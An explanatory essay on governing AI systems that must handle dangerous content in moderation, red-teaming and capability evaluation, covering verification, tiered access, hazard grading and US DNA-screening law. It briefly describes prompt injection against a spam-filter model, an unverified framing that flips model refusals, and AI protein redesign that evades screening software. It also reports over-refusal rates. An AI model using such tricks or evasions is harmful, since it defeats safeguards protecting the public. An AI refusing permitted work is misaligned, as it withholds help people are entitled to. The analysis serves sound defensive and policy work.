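# Governing AI systems whose legitimate roles require engaging with dangerous content

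## Jobs that require dangerous content, and why blanket refusal fails them

Companies train AI models to refuse some requests. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude will normally decline to explain how to build a bomb or to write a threat against a named person. These are requests for dangerous content, meaning text, code, images or data that could help someone cause serious harm, or whose possession is itself harmful or illegal. Refusal matters little to most users, because they never ask for such content. But some jobs require handling it. Somebody has to read threats to remove them, and somebody has to find out whether a new model could help a person make a weapon. AI systems now do some of this work, and a model that refuses everything dangerous cannot do it.

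The provider is the company that develops a model and sets its safeguards. The deployer is the organisation that runs the model for a particular job, such as a social network that uses it to sort reported posts. Most providers train the model to refuse some requests and also run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and can block or reroute them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) states that such real-time safeguards may block or limit some outputs. A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request.

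### Three jobs

Suppose a social network receives a report about this comment: "I know which bus you take home. See you Thursday." An AI moderator has to read the comment, and probably the thread around it, to decide whether it is a threat or a plan between friends. The job doesn't require writing threats. The most extreme case is child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) presents a classifier for use in child-safety systems. Nobody may produce such images, but a system has to examine them to find them.

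Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A bank about to launch a customer-service chatbot might have a second AI system write five hundred messages that try to talk the chatbot into revealing a stranger's balance. The messages need to be good, because feeble attacks would not show whether the chatbot is secure. The same applies to ordinary software security. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a request to carry out an attack can have defensive value, because defenders attack their own systems to test them.

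Some evaluations measure whether a model can help with a dangerous task. For example, testers might ask a model practical virology questions and compare its answers with those of specialists. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites research by Götting and colleagues, who found that frontier models had more tacit knowledge of the field than 94% of expert virologists. If the model refuses the questions, the testers can't measure what it could tell someone who got past the refusal.

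Preparing a test can also require dangerous content. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when a harmless instruction, such as "translate this", comes with a harmful text. To create the texts, they had an uncensored model, one trained to comply with every request, write questions and answers in ten categories, and kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. They excluded child sexual abuse material. Refusals by the large providers would not have prevented this, because the researchers used a small model with no provider to check who was asking or why.

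### Reading dangerous content and producing it

The moderator mostly reads dangerous content, while the red-teamer mostly produces it. The evaluator often does both, supplying dangerous questions and collecting dangerous answers.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, allowed a model to translate, summarise or classify text that the user had pasted in, even if the result would otherwise have been off limits. The model could not add new dangerous material, fill in missing parts or correct instructions for doing harm. OpenAI reasoned that a user who already has a text gains little from a transformed copy, and that legitimate work such as content moderation depends on these transformations. Research was not an accepted reason for producing new dangerous material. The exception did not cover sexual content involving minors, which a model could not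 even translate.

That rule works well for an AI moderator, but under it an evaluator who needs new hazardous material can't get any, however good the reason. OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new document as reorganised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

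Chu and colleagues argue that a model should stop when it meets material that could harm the public, even if its task is only to transform the text. They compare the model to a professional translator, whose code of ethics forbids translating such material. They gave nine models nine harmless tasks to perform on harmful texts. Averaged across models, translation led to harmful output for about 51% of the texts. Llama 3 produced harmful output on an average of fewer than 0.2 of the nine tasks per text, while Qwen3 did so on almost four.

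A faithful translation of a hateful text is itself hateful, so the 51% figure mainly measures how often the models followed instructions. The harm depends on who can read the translation. Translating a weapons manual lets people use it who could not before. OpenAI's reasoning looks weak here, because someone who has a document in a language they cannot read does not really have its contents. Translating a threat for a moderator who does not know the language does not have this problem, and refusing would leave the threat online. Answering only "threat" or "not a threat" is safer still, because it passes on almost none of the original. Reading and producing dangerous content are therefore probably best thought of as the ends of a scale, with translation somewhere in the middle.

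### Who holds the role

In some cases a human holds the role and uses an AI system as a tool, as when a security researcher asks a chatbot to help demonstrate a software flaw. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get. Providers would verify the person making the request, allowing dual-use requests (useful for both defence and attack) from authenticated researchers and blocking them from most users.

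In other cases the AI system itself holds the role. The 2025 Model Spec gives a harmless example in which a developer sets up a model as a spam filter for blog comments and tells it to answer only yes or no. One comment advertises a cryptocurrency and then tells any language models reading it that it is not spam, but the model should still classify it as spam. In a role like this, the deployer gives the instructions once, and no human chooses each item or reads each answer. The material comes from strangers, some of whom have reason to manipulate the answer.

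Whoever approves such a system cannot check a model's credentials as they would a researcher's, so they have to look at the deployer and the particular set-up. An AI system may also act as well as write. Linder and colleagues suggest that an organisation might let a model give guidance or code while forbidding it to carry out the same steps itself. If a red-teaming system runs its own attacks, a person no longer has the chance to reconsider before they are carried out.

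### Wybitul's argument

Wybitul, a researcher at ETH Zurich, begins with a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but someone hoping to make a virus harder for the immune system to stop might want it too. Wybitul says such requests lie in a grey zone, where the harm depends on who is asking and why, which the wording doesn't reveal.

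A system that receives only the text has no basis for treating the two people differently when they ask the same question. If it refuses, it turns away the vaccine designer, and if it answers, it also helps the other person. Improving the system's grasp of language does not solve this, because the text does not contain the fact that distinguishes them. For the same reason, Wybitul treats resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, as a separate problem. Answering grey-zone questions can also do more damage than any single answer would suggest, since a person can break a harmful project into questions that each look mundane.

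A user's explanation doesn't establish that a request is legitimate, because anyone can type "I work on vaccines". Linder and colleagues wrote two different introductions to the same cybersecurity request, which was to collect files that looked like passwords from a company's cloud storage and then clear the logs. Three frontier models refused the request with one introduction and complied with the other. This is only one pair of prompts, but it shows that an unverified sentence can determine whether a model complies.

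In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, the company accepts that Claude typically cannot verify what people say about themselves, but it still gives such claims some weight. Claude should be more willing to discuss medication doses, for example, if a deployer says the model is working with intensive-care teams. A person who lies to get help takes on part of the blame for what follows. This seems a fair way to assign responsibility, though it does little to help anyone harmed as a result.

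Wybitul concludes that the context has to come from outside the conversation, through an identity check, an institutional affiliation or an official certificate. The system would refuse grey-zone requests by default and open particular categories of content to users with the right credentials. Wybitul did not build or test this proposal.

Verification is easiest to justify where a model already refuses. A user who ignores the new option is no worse off than before, and one who completes the check gains something. Safety does not suffer if the checks keep out nearly all bad actors, but that is a demanding condition. Where models currently answer freely, a check burdens honest people. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system demanding verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and compares this with the roughly 0.5% that Constitutional Classifiers,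 a set of safety classifiers from Anthropic, wrongly refuse. But 0.85% is an average over all users, including those who use AI for recipes and spreadsheets, and a working virologist would face the check constantly.

The argument also has a gap. Wybitul says that the harm depends on who asks and why, but credentials mostly establish who. A certificate shows that someone has training and an employer, which makes a good purpose likely but doesn't guarantee it. Verification still makes misuse rarer and easier to trace, which may well be enough for most of the grey zone.

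### Requests that are dangerous whoever asks

Linder and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular, agree that stated intent is worthless as evidence, but they think the content of a request can settle more of the grey zone than Wybitul's example suggests. They had experts rate cybersecurity requests while ignoring the stated purpose. The experts considered how much of an attack the model would be performing, how much harm that attack could do, and how much skill the work takes. They also considered how much the answer would help a defender and how often legitimate users make such a request. The cloud-storage request scored badly with either introduction, because defenders seldom need to search everywhere for passwords and then wipe the logs.

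This shrinks the grey zone but does not eliminate it. Many requests look harmful or harmless on their technical substance alone, so there is no need to verify who is asking. But a request to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them gets a high score for its contribution to an attack, and it is also what a company pays a red-teamer to do. The ratings are also uncertain, and Linder and colleagues call the labels for legitimate frequency highly subjective. They suggest tiered access for verified users as an extension of their scheme, so the two proposals are more compatible than they first appear.

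Anthropic asks Claude to imagine that 1,000 people have sent the same message and to choose the best single policy for all of them. Claude can reasonably say which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, because most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find. But Anthropic also says Claude should decline some tasks even if only one in a million people who ask could use them to harm others.

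Let *p* be the share of askers who would do harm, *B* the benefit of helping an honest asker and *H* the harm from helping a dishonest one. Answering does more good than harm when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, or equivalently when *H*/*B* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. If one asker in 1,000 would do harm, answering is better than refusing as long as the harm is less than 999 times the benefit. At one in a million, the limit is 999,999 times. Verification lowers *p*, so it can justify answers that would be reckless to offer the public. But if *H* is the death of a great many people, the checks must be close to perfect to justify answering.

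Anthropic puts serious help towards chemical or biological weapons in this last group. Claude should withhold it even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because the risk of assisting a malicious actor is too high. That judgement depends on the chance of error, so a sufficiently trustworthy check could in principle change it. Producing sexual content involving minors, however, is harmful in itself, so no credential or verification could make a request for it acceptable. A detection system still has to examine such images, and a single list of topics forbidden for both reading and producing would block that work.

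Refusing everything that sounds dangerous would avoid these judgements, but it would also cause harm. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. In the three jobs the harm is fairly clear, since threats would stay online and weaknesses would go unnoticed until an attacker found them.

### Why the life sciences are the usual comparison

Biologists faced a version of this problem long before AI companies did. Vaccine developers often have to grow the virus they hope to stop, and laboratories that diagnose a disease need samples of it to check that their tests work. A ban on dangerous material would have removed the risk but also ended this protective work. Instead, companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, the US Federal Select Agent Program registers and inspects laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and institutional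 committees review risky experiments before they start.

Wybitul draws directly on this tradition, proposing that providers base their content categories on biosafety levels, which grade the precautions a laboratory must take, and on US policy for dual-use research. These models need adapting because existing rules mostly list organisms and compounds, whereas a provider has to sort pieces of knowledge. A single pathogen involves many of these, some in every textbook and others far more sensitive. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since it already lists the precursors of certain weapons as well as the weapons themselves. A harder problem is that information can be copied. A laboratory can lock its vials in a freezer and count them each month, but a paragraph of instructions can be copied to a thousand places within a day without the original going missing.

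## Deciding what content each job needs

Before discussing who may have access, the people planning a deployment should write down the least dangerous content that would still let the system do its job, because nobody can copy content the model never produced. Software engineers follow a similar rule, the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes tiered access as a way to match capability to "demonstrated need". A team that asks for "an unrestricted model for safety work" hasn't yet demonstrated a need, because it hasn't said what content the work requires.

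OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec recommended a written record of this kind for AI agents that carry out errands such as booking a business trip. The record would list the tools the agent may use, its spending limit and when it must stop. A moderation or red-teaming system needs the same record with extra lines about content. OpenAI also warned against setting the limits too tightly, because people who have to confirm every trivial step get used to confirming everything.

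The extra lines should cover what the system will do with dangerous material and how much harm the result could cause.

### The ladder of operations

Take a fraudulent email that pretends to come from a bank. An AI system could do any of the following, and each step passes on or creates more dangerous content than the one above it:

- Label the email as "fraud" or "not fraud".
- Summarise or translate it: "The sender poses as the customer's bank and asks for a password."
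- Quote the sentence that asks for the password.
- Generate an example, meaning a new fraudulent email.
- Generate a working tool, such as a fake login page that collects the passwords.

The biggest gap is between quoting dangerous content and generating an example of it, because quoted content comes from someone else. The 2025 Model Spec drew its main line between the two and allowed quoting in the right setting. A model asked for an example of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful could give one antisemitic line, as long as it labeled the line as propaganda and explained what was wrong with it. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI also stated that the exception for transforming text covered only information, so a model could not carry out a forbidden action just because someone called it a translation.

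Most moderation needs only the less dangerous operations near the top of this list, because the moderator's job is to decide whether a post should be removed, and a label is enough for that. If a person reviews the decision, a summary or translation may help, and the platform may want to quote the offending sentence to the user who wrote it. A moderation team might also want invented examples of a new scam to test its classifier, but that is a separate task with its own permission, since the system that reads live posts never needs to write scams.

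A red-teamer usually has to go further down the list, because describing an attack doesn't show that it works. Testing a bank's chatbot requires real attack messages, and in software security the tester may need a program that can actually break in. But some red-teaming work, such as sorting last month's attacks by type, requires only labels.

The danger depends on the subject matter as well as the operation. A faithful summary of a weapons manual could do far more harm than a working tool for sending spam, so the record also needs a hazard grade.

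### Grading tools, data and knowledge

The most detailed scheme for AI tools is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It sorts tools such as protein-design programs into four risk levels. These tools usually can't refuse requests as a chatbot can. A pilot test in *Benchmarking Biosafety in Generative Protein Design* gave the design model RFdiffusion benign, ambiguous and malicious specifications, and the model refused none of them. Whoever releases such a tool therefore has to control who can use it.

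| Risk level | Carter and Butchello's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
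| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on what different variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

An "identifiable, legitimate user" passes an automated email or phone check and has some affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, the user also has a call with the developer or shows government identification, and gives evidence, such as publications, of belonging to the scientific community. To show a specific project, the user provides paperwork, such as a grant, or a colleague who can confirm the plans. For their riskiest orders, companies that sell DNA often also ask for signed approval from a biosafety officer.

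Above level 1, the requirement is one step lower for a hosted service, because the developer can monitor its use and keep the safeguards in place. Someone who has the full model can remove the safeguards and pass the model on to others.

Developers grade their own tools. Carter and Butchello point them to a rubric from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The rubric sets out ways someone could misuse each type of tool. A developer should consider a higher grade if the tool relies on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. Ideally the assessment would also draw on knowledge of how weapons programmes operate and who might want to start one, but most developers lack access to this expertise. In many of the organisations Carter and Butchello studied, staff had judged the risk ad hoc, with little guidance.

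The developers' incentives may matter even more. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic who sits on promotion committees, points out that these committees reward open code and open models, and most would give little credit for a managed release. An academic grading a new tool therefore has a career reason to choose level 1, the only level at which everyone may have the full model, so somebody else should probably check the grade.

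*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes intervening earlier, by grading the data that biological models learn from. It sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which are named after laboratory biosafety levels but don't correspond to them. The vast majority of biological data would be BDL-0, with no restrictions. BDL-1 covers data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. BDL-2 covers traits such as the ability to jump between species, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics. BDL-3 covers how human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment. BDL-4 covers variants that do these things better than known natural strains. The controls tighten from managed access at BDL-1, to accreditation of the user's identity and approval of the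 particular use, to screening in advance at BDL-4.

Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, each left out certain viral data, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human-infecting viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

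However, these experiments mostly concern raw sequences, which on their own are classed as BDL-1. The higher levels are based on the assumption that functional data, meaning measurements of what a variant does, contribute most to dangerous capabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach generalises, BDL-1 data would be more dangerous than their grade implies, and the scale would need revising.

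Unlike Carter and Butchello, they don't want the people who create the material to have the last word. Under their proposal, the US Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could appeal. The deadline is there because existing committees that control genetic data can take months to answer a request.

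Wybitul divides the material more finely, into separate pieces of knowledge. Working with a dangerous pathogen, for example, might require knowing how to obtain, grow and purify it, and how to run the specialised equipment. Experts would judge how often each piece of knowledge serves harmless and harmful purposes, and the AI provider would use their advice to grade each one separately. In Wybitul's illustration, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

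This suits a chatbot, which answers one question at a time. Many laboratories purify proteins without wanting a dangerous virus, so it makes sense to allow questions about one subject and not the other. But Wybitul concedes that some harmful tasks may consist entirely of steps that honest researchers need. Giving every step a low grade would leave the whole task open, and giving every step a high grade would hinder ordinary research. Nobody has collected the evidence for such grades, and they could prove as subjective as Linder and colleagues' cybersecurity ratings.

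### Lists and consequences

A provider could avoid much of this judgement by banning a list of named organisms or topics, much as the US government's list of select agents names the pathogens and toxins it regulates. Lists are predictable because a researcher can look up the rule before starting work and two reviewers will normally reach the same answer. Software can also do much of the checking.

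A list of hazards contains only those that somebody has already thought of. Companies that make DNA use software to screen orders for sequences of concern. Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign proteins of concern so that the software might no longer recognise the sequences that encode them. Defenders have since mitigated this weakness, but the general problem remains because a new design need not closely resemble anything on the list.

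Banning a topic also blocks harmless requests. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks whether Ebola is on the select agent list, and the model answers that it is. A filter that blocked every mention of Ebola would withhold this fact about public regulation.

The alternative is to ask what somebody could do with the answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to test whether chatbots refuse the right biology questions. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 questions, and reviewers approved each one by consensus. The most dangerous set covers knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. A middle set covers dual-use research that should be available to verified scientists. The rest is ordinary biology, including safe questions about alarming subjects, and models should answer all of it. Some of the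 dangerous questions omit the organism's name so that a model can't pass by spotting a word.

Consequence tests catch more, but they can be vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US policies that ask scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because reviewers without the right expertise have to apply an uncertain standard. Their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all use the same phrase, though they treat these definitions as a first draft that the proposed board would turn into technical rules specifying virus families, types of data and quantities.

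Marshall and colleagues' results suggest that current practice is far from a common line on what to refuse. They tested 52 models between April and July 2026 on the 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. Only ten of these questions were refused by every model in at least seven of ten attempts. Nine of the ten came from the most dangerous set, and the other concerned a select agent. Overall refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered every question on one dangerous theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name.

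Some of this probably reflects indifference, since a developer that makes no effort to block biology questions has not set a boundary. But even the careful developers disagreed with the specialists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the questions it should have answered, and most of its mistakes were on subjects close to the boundary. The trade-off between refusing dangerous questions and answering harmless ones can improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5% within weeks, with almost no change on the harmless ones.

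It makes sense for experts to reason about consequences when they write the rules, and for everyone else to work from a list that the experts revise often. US life-sciences policy also moved towards consequences in 2026. Marshall and colleagues combine the two approaches by tagging questions about select agents, so that a provider could block them even for scientists who have access to the middle set.

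Revision has to be fast, because the right grade can change within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that this exception would be hardest to apply when it matters most. Researchers shared the first genome of the virus on January 10, 2020, and vaccine developers were using data on how it binds to human cells before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to open the data before anyone knew how serious the virus was. An automatic trigger would avoid the wait, though someone would have to choose it in advance.

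### When a substitute will do

Often a job doesn't need the dangerous material and can use redacted or synthetic content instead. Redacted content is the original with the hazardous details removed. In the Model Spec, for example, OpenAI illustrated a request that a model should refuse with a question about multiplying a pathogen, but blanked out the pathogen's name and part of the procedure. A reader can still see why the model should refuse. Synthetic content is invented for the purpose, such as fictional bank customers whose balances an attacker can try to steal.

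Proxy content is harmless but resembles the dangerous material in the respect that matters for the test. Wittmann's work on DNA screening left it unclear whether the redesigned toxins would function, and making them to find out would have been alarming. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, redesigned safe proteins instead. The AI tools produced versions whose predicted structures resembled the originals, but these did not necessarily remain active. They concluded that the tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein to escape the screening software while keeping its activity.

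This answered a question about dangerous proteins without anyone making one. The answer assumes that dangerous proteins respond to redesign in roughly the same way as safe ones, which is plausible, but the proxies alone can't confirm it. Other substitutes test less of the real task. RAND gave AI agents toy tasks with two biological design tools to see whether they could navigate a tool's code, recognise what information they needed and perform basic operations. An agent that fails these tasks is unlikely to be much help with a difficult design, but passing them shows only that it can operate the tool.

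To test whether a model refuses dangerous questions, an evaluator has to ask some, because the model has no reason to refuse a harmless proxy such as a question about baker's yeast. But the evaluator may not need the answers. Marshall and colleagues had other AI models record whether each response contained the substance of what the question requested, without judging whether it was accurate. That is enough to measure refusals, but it can't establish how much an answer would help someone. Somebody with the relevant expertise has to assess the answer itself to determine that, and this should require a separate approval.

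Moderation allows less substitution. A platform can hide the names in a reported thread, but it can't hide the threat that the moderator has to judge.

### What stays closed to everyone

Each of these schemes puts something off limits to everyone, though sometimes that is a form of access rather than a subject. Under Carter and Butchello's framework, a scientist with the right project can get a level 4 tool, but nobody may pass on a tool from level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would let approved scientists work with the most sensitive data inside a secure computing environment, but nobody could take a model trained on the most hazardous material out of it.

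Chatbot providers also put some subjects off limits. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the only content a model could never produce was sexual content involving minors, and OpenAI said it kept this category small to maximise users' freedom. The rule for weapons instructions was slightly looser because it had an exception for transforming text. Anthropic's absolute prohibitions are broader, since they also cover serious help with biological weapons. Marshall and colleagues propose removing the content they consider most dangerous from training data and having models refuse to provide it to anyone except specially vetted researchers, who would check that the removal had worked.

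Nobody's credentials matter for content that is harmful in itself. The argument for closing off dangerous knowledge, however, depends on how many people would have access. Suppose each approved user independently has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe with the content. The chance that at least one of *n* users does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is one in 10,000, fifty users create a risk of about 0.5%, while 5,000 users create a risk of about 39%. Vetting that is good enough for a small team of testers may therefore be far too weak for a whole profession. Marshall and colleagues also warn that users may share or fake credentials.

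One objection is that blocking a subject on one model achieves little if another will answer questions about it. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 questions that models should refuse, so a strict provider may mostly be inconveniencing honest people. The objection is serious but weaker than that number suggests, because the test did not check whether the answers were correct, and a more capable model could give better ones. Marshall and colleagues see the gap between models as a reason for all developers to adopt the same minimum standard.

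Defenders may also need the closed material. Marshall and colleagues put detailed guidance on evading DNA screening in their most dangerous set, but the people who run the screening have to study its weaknesses to fix them. Carter and Butchello report that Microsoft and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, arranged tiered access to the data and tools from a study of these weaknesses. A permanent ban with no exceptions would have blocked useful work.

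A general access scheme for a profession should probably exclude content that very few honest users need and that could be catastrophic if misused even once. Those few users can apply individually. Content that is abusive in itself should not be available even by individual application.

### Six tasks worked through

The table below applies these steps to the three jobs. A grade is low if misuse would at worst distress someone or cost them a little money, medium if it could seriously harm a person or company, and high if it could contribute to many deaths. "Closed" means nobody may produce the content.

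| Task | Operation | Hazard grade | Would a substitute do? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator: decide whether a reported comment is a threat | Label | Low | No, but the platform can hide names | Read the thread and return a label |
| Moderator: find child sexual abuse images among uploads | Label | Closed | No, the system has to examine the uploads | A dedicated classifier returns a score, with no descriptions or copies |
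| Red-teamer: try to talk a bank's chatbot into revealing a balance | Generate an example | Low | Yes, invented customers | Write attack messages and send them to a test copy of the chatbot |
| Red-teamer: prove that an intruder could exploit a flaw in a client's software | Generate a working tool | Medium | Partly, since the program can do something harmless once inside | Build the tool and run it on the client's test system until an agreed date |
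| Evaluator: check whether a public model refuses dangerous biology questions | Label the model's responses | High | Not for the questions, but a label can replace each answer | Ask the questions with all safeguards on and keep only "refused" or "answered" |
| Evaluator: find out whether an AI agent can redesign a dangerous protein | Generate a working tool | High | Yes, at first, using harmless proteins | Harmless proteins only |

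The child-safety task combines the mildest operation with the strictest grade. It can go ahead because the classifier returns only a score. The evaluator checking refusals doesn't need a less restricted model (one with some or all of its safeguards removed), because the test measures those safeguards.

The software task is harder to settle because a harmless program removes the damage at the end of the attack, but the tester has still built a way in. A reviewer might reasonably raise the grade to high if the client is a hospital. In the protein task, harmless substitutes are enough as long as the agent fails. If the agent starts to succeed, the evaluator will have a stronger reason to ask for the real sequences, and should have to write a new request explaining what they could not learn from the harmless proteins.

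## Verifying who holds the role

Specifying what a job needs is of little use if the applicant has made up the job. Before granting access, a provider has to use evidence from outside the conversation to check that the applicant really is, for example, a red-teamer or a virologist. Companies that make DNA to order have practised a version of this role verification for about twenty years, and their experience is probably the best guide AI providers have.

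### How DNA companies check an order

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that such a service could also help somebody build a virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the safeguards that followed as a progression of reactive steps. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010.

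A careful DNA supplier first runs each order through software that looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, an employee follows up, perhaps by asking what the experiment is for. If the answer doesn't resolve the concern, the company reports the order to the authorities.

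Most orders are harmless, and the sequence check lets the company concentrate on the few that aren't obviously so. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explains that the 2024 US framework required the software to examine each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. A company could exempt a sequence that matched the list but posed no known risk. The customer check then has to distinguish a vaccine laboratory from someone who wants the same fragment to cause harm.

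IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* recounts how journalists from *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA in 2006 and had it sent to a residential address. Both the sequence and the address should have raised an alarm, but both checks failed. Wittmann's later work with AI-redesigned proteins tested only the screening software.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-team tests. The industry probably doesn't meet these targets yet, since a funder would be unlikely to choose them if it did. Sentinel Bio also wants companies to limit what they disclose, so that a bad actor can't tell which of them might let an order through.

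AI providers can't copy all of the checks that DNA companies use. A DNA company can hold an order for a week while it calls the customer's university, but a chatbot user expects an answer in seconds. Providers therefore check people in advance and then rely on the account to identify them. A DNA company also ships to a physical address, which gives some evidence of who the customer is, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to whoever has logged in.

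### The law on DNA screening

For most of this history no US law required the checks. In April 2024 the White House released a framework that would require researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy from suppliers that followed it. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department page, records that an executive order of May 5, 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The order did not explicitly rescind it, but an analysis for the California Legislature noted that Pennsylvania State University's website described it as paused, and this confusion lasted eighteen months.

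The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it. People with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records. Every order of 50 or more nucleotides must go through screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The rules take full effect in October 2027.

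The biggest improvement may be that NIST will red-team the software and the suppliers. The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' own declarations that they met the requirements. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, so researchers won't have to rely on those declarations.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Except for limited offline use, the machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised. This is a closer parallel to AI than the mail-order business is, because software has to clear each job as it arrives, much as a safety classifier checks each request.

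*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) collects American scientists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried that someone could divide an order among several suppliers. AI providers face the same problem, since a person can divide a project among several chatbots and each provider sees only its own part.

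Privately funded laboratories remain outside the policy. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would cover them by regulating everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would require suppliers to verify each customer's identity and legitimacy, undergo red-team tests at random intervals, and submit information to a shared system for detecting split orders. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the bill in January 2026, but in mid-November NTI was still asking Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The sponsors will have to introduce their bills again then.

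California has gone further with AB 1864, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires anyone who makes synthetic DNA in California or sells it to a customer there to follow the federal framework and post a public attestation. The penalty is up to $5,000 a day. But the law accepts only the September 2024 version of the framework, and the White House replaced that version five weeks later. A supplier with federally funded customers in California will have to satisfy both versions, at least until the Legislature amends the law. Naming a specific document in a statute gives companies certainty, but it's a poor way to regulate something that changes this fast.

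The US advocacy group ARI (2026) reported in January that the European Commission had included gene synthesis screening in a biotechnology bill. The UK government has issued *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers.

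The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory checks on customers who order synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter, which GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) prints in full, describes screening as one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures available. These companies mostly write the access rules for their own models.

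### Four questions

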